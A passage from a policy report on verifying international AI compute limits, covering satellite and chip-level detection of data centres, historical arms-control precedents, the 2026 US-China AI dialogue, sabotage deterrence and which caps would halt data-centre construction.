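Satellite images can reveal large undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a test but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites often have cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building, while a one-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Electricity records also help, because chips draw power steadily day and night. But cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and a foreign government needs the local utility's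 cooperation to see the records.

Inspectors on site could count the declared chips, install tamper-proof cameras and make surprise visits to suspicious buildings. Nuclear inspectors do similar work, but no agreement yet sends foreign inspectors into AI data centres. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, they could have the power cut and confirm that it stayed off. This last resort would be reliable but expensive for the owner.

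Checking what the chips are running is the least developed part. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical methods:

- Security features inside the chips record traces of what they do.
- Devices on the cables between chips copy the data they exchange.
- Sensors measure power use and other physical signs of activity.

Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted to see whether the results matched. They could use the power readings to help check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing. Ideally, they would do this without seeing the model, since a company won't open its data centre to people who might steal its most valuable product.

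Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably evade all three methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start much sooner. How well they worked would depend on how many people a secret project needed and how loyal those people were.

### How small a cluster can hide

The table shows how long clusters of H100s would need to reach two proposed limits. MIRI's draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. The times assume every chip runs at full speed. Chips in real training runs usually average less than half of that, so the runs would take more than twice as long.

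| H100s | Power at 1.4 kW each | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually visible to satellites |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | 317 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
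| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | 2,000 years | No distinctive sign from outside |

A cluster of 100,000 chips draws as much power as more than 100,000 American homes, while 16 chips draw as much as about 20. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters of at least 10,000 chips, assuming each chip draws about 1 kW. At 1.4 kW per chip, the threshold falls to about 7,000 chips. Both figures assume the owner isn't trying to hide the cluster. If a state disguised the site, Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

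Satellites would do little to enforce MIRI's limit. A thousand hidden chips could break it in about a month at realistic speeds, and nothing about the building would reveal them. Governments would have to rely on chip records and informers. The looser limit is far easier to check, because breaking it within a year takes a cluster that is very hard to hide. But it would allow training runs more than 300 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

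### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

If better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, a violator would need fewer chips every year. Suppose governments want to prevent an AI system that needs 10²⁷ operations today. A violator would have to run 100,000 chips for four months to build it. Two years later, about 11,000 chips drawing 16 megawatts could produce the same system in the same time. After three years, it would take about 3,700 chips drawing 5 megawatts, which satellites would probably miss. The run would then need only about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it wouldn't break the original rule.

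Governments could lower the cap each year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Hidden chips also wear out, but better training methods could more than make up for the loss. Even if nine tenths of the chips had failed after six years, the rest could do 73 times as much useful training as the whole set could at first, provided methods kept improving at the same rate.

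A ban on research into training methods would slow this, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave estimating how much to future work. They also exclude consumer graphics chips, which millions of people own and a secret project might eventually use.

### What made earlier treaties hold or fail

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for a limit on total compute. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with some exceptions, and to scrap dozens of ships, some of them half finished. The treaty limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each.

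These limits held for over a decade without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, so no government could gain much by cheating before the others noticed. The governments also wanted to save money. Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget.

After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, countries competed by building cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. Similarly, a cap on AI training would probably lead companies to spend more on chips for serving customers. The naval limits ended after 1936 because Japan no longer accepted a smaller fleet. China might likewise object to an agreement that preserved the American lead in chips.

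Saving money would give governments a weaker motive for a limit today because shareholders and lenders pay for most data centres. A cap could keep rival companies from overspending, as the contest model suggests, but it would reduce governments' tax revenue and perhaps economic growth. A cap would be easier to accept after a financial slump, when companies wanted to build less anyway.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did better. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. A few large companies made most of these chemicals and soon had affordable substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Members can also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, without negotiating a new treaty. That rule would suit a compute cap that had to keep falling.

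In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Air measurements would not reveal a secret training run in the same way. Compute also has no ready substitute. People could still buy refrigerators after the Montreal Protocol, but a strict limit on training would keep customers from getting the more capable AI they wanted.

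Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium much as a registry would count chips. They are good at watching declared sites, but Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1992 they found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea expelled them ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given plenty of warning, but other governments failed to stop the programme.

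Governments would have much less warning with AI than with nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect missing bomb-ready material within about a month. A country that left a compute agreement with a one-gigawatt site of H100s could pass even the looser limit of 10²⁷ operations in about 16 days. Inspectors would have to be on site all the time, and other governments would need to agree on their response beforehand.

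The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed before anyone could test its inspections. The United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

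An AI agreement faces a similar obstacle, because the leading country doesn't want to give up its advantage and the country behind doesn't want to make its disadvantage permanent. MIRI's draft avoids part of the problem because the United States and China would stop at the same time and each would have a veto. But both would keep their existing chips, and the United States has far more of them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

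American officials now use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so talks on "super intelligence" aren't necessarily about the vastly superhuman systems that MIRI wants to prevent. Donald Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said China had agreed to the term, but China's foreign ministry still called the talks an AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

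Neither the Chinese nor the US government welcomed Dario Amodei's call for slower development in September. China's foreign ministry replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

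Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Such reporting would help with a future agreement because officials would learn more about what happens inside the laboratories.

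Trump still said after the meeting that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed it led China by at least a year, twice MIRI's estimate, and said he didn't want to share American technology. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

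In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government tightened the controls on Chinese access to chips abroad.

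Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. A narrower understanding from November 2024 is better documented. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments recorded Joe Biden and Xi's agreement that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

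None of these steps limits compute, so both countries could honour all of them and still build data centres as fast as they liked. American chip controls do restrict where compute goes, but the United States imposed them on China without an agreement.

The mood had not changed by December. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal 2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post's reporting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A serious scare could make one more likely. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated fairly quickly after the Cuban missile crisis.

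### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that states can restrain each other without a treaty. In their view, no major power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating it. The threatened state would first use cyberattacks to disrupt training and, if that failed, might attack data centres or their power supply. Since every state would expect this, none would risk the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

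The idea is attractive because it needs neither inspectors nor trust, and large states already have the means to carry out such attacks. But a state would have to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, at a project that had become dangerous only gradually, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an obvious attack. Critics at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, have warned that the approach could encourage preventive attacks and make war more likely.

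Sabotage might also achieve little. In September the IEA was tracking 93 large AI sites, so destroying an average one would remove about 1 per cent of their total capacity. A developer with copies of its model could continue elsewhere. As training methods improved, developers could also use smaller clusters, which would be as hard for an attacker to find as for an inspector.

The threat of attack would be more credible if governments had first agreed on what was forbidden. A violator would then know which action would provoke an attack, and other states would be less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a wider war. MIRI's draft allows this kind of disruption as a last resort.

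The threat of sabotage alone probably wouldn't slow the build-out. It targets the training of the most advanced AI, so companies could keep adding chips to serve customers, and fear of sabotage might lead them to build spare data centres. A war in which states actually bombed data centres could stop construction.

### Which limits would halt construction

An agreement could do a great deal for safety without much affecting construction, or the reverse. The table compares the main possibilities.

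| What governments agree | Could they check it now? | Likely effect on construction |
|---|---|---|
| Factories supply only replacement chips | Largely, at a small number of plants | A halt to growth in the number of chips |
| Factories make no more chips per year than now | Largely, at the same plants | A slowdown, with the total still rising |
| No new training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Only at declared or large sites | Probably a sharp slowdown |
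| No new training runs above 10²⁷ operations | Yes, for two or three years | Fewer giant training sites, but more building for customers |
| Shared safety tests or longer gaps between models | Partly, with evaluators inside companies | Little |
| An incident channel or human control of military decisions | Partly, but neither concerns chips | None |

Limiting chip production is the most effective way to stop the build-out and one of the easiest to check, because governments would need to watch only a few known factories. Better training methods would let owners do more with each chip, but they wouldn't raise the number of chips that could be made under the limit. New chips would be more powerful than the ones they replaced, so total computing capacity would keep rising slowly unless governments limited that too.

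A limit on AI computing would need the agreement of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, whose companies control the main steps in making the chips. China makes few AI chips so far, so growth could almost stop at first even if China didn't join. But Chinese factories would then have a strong incentive to expand, and an American government worried about losing its lead would be unlikely to accept that expansion for long.

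Nvidia and TSMC would also lose nearly all their AI chip sales, because replacements would come to only about 3 per cent of the past year's purchases, as calculated earlier. Their governments would want compensation. The Montreal Protocol's fund has paid out a few billion dollars since 1991, less than Nvidia now sells in a week.
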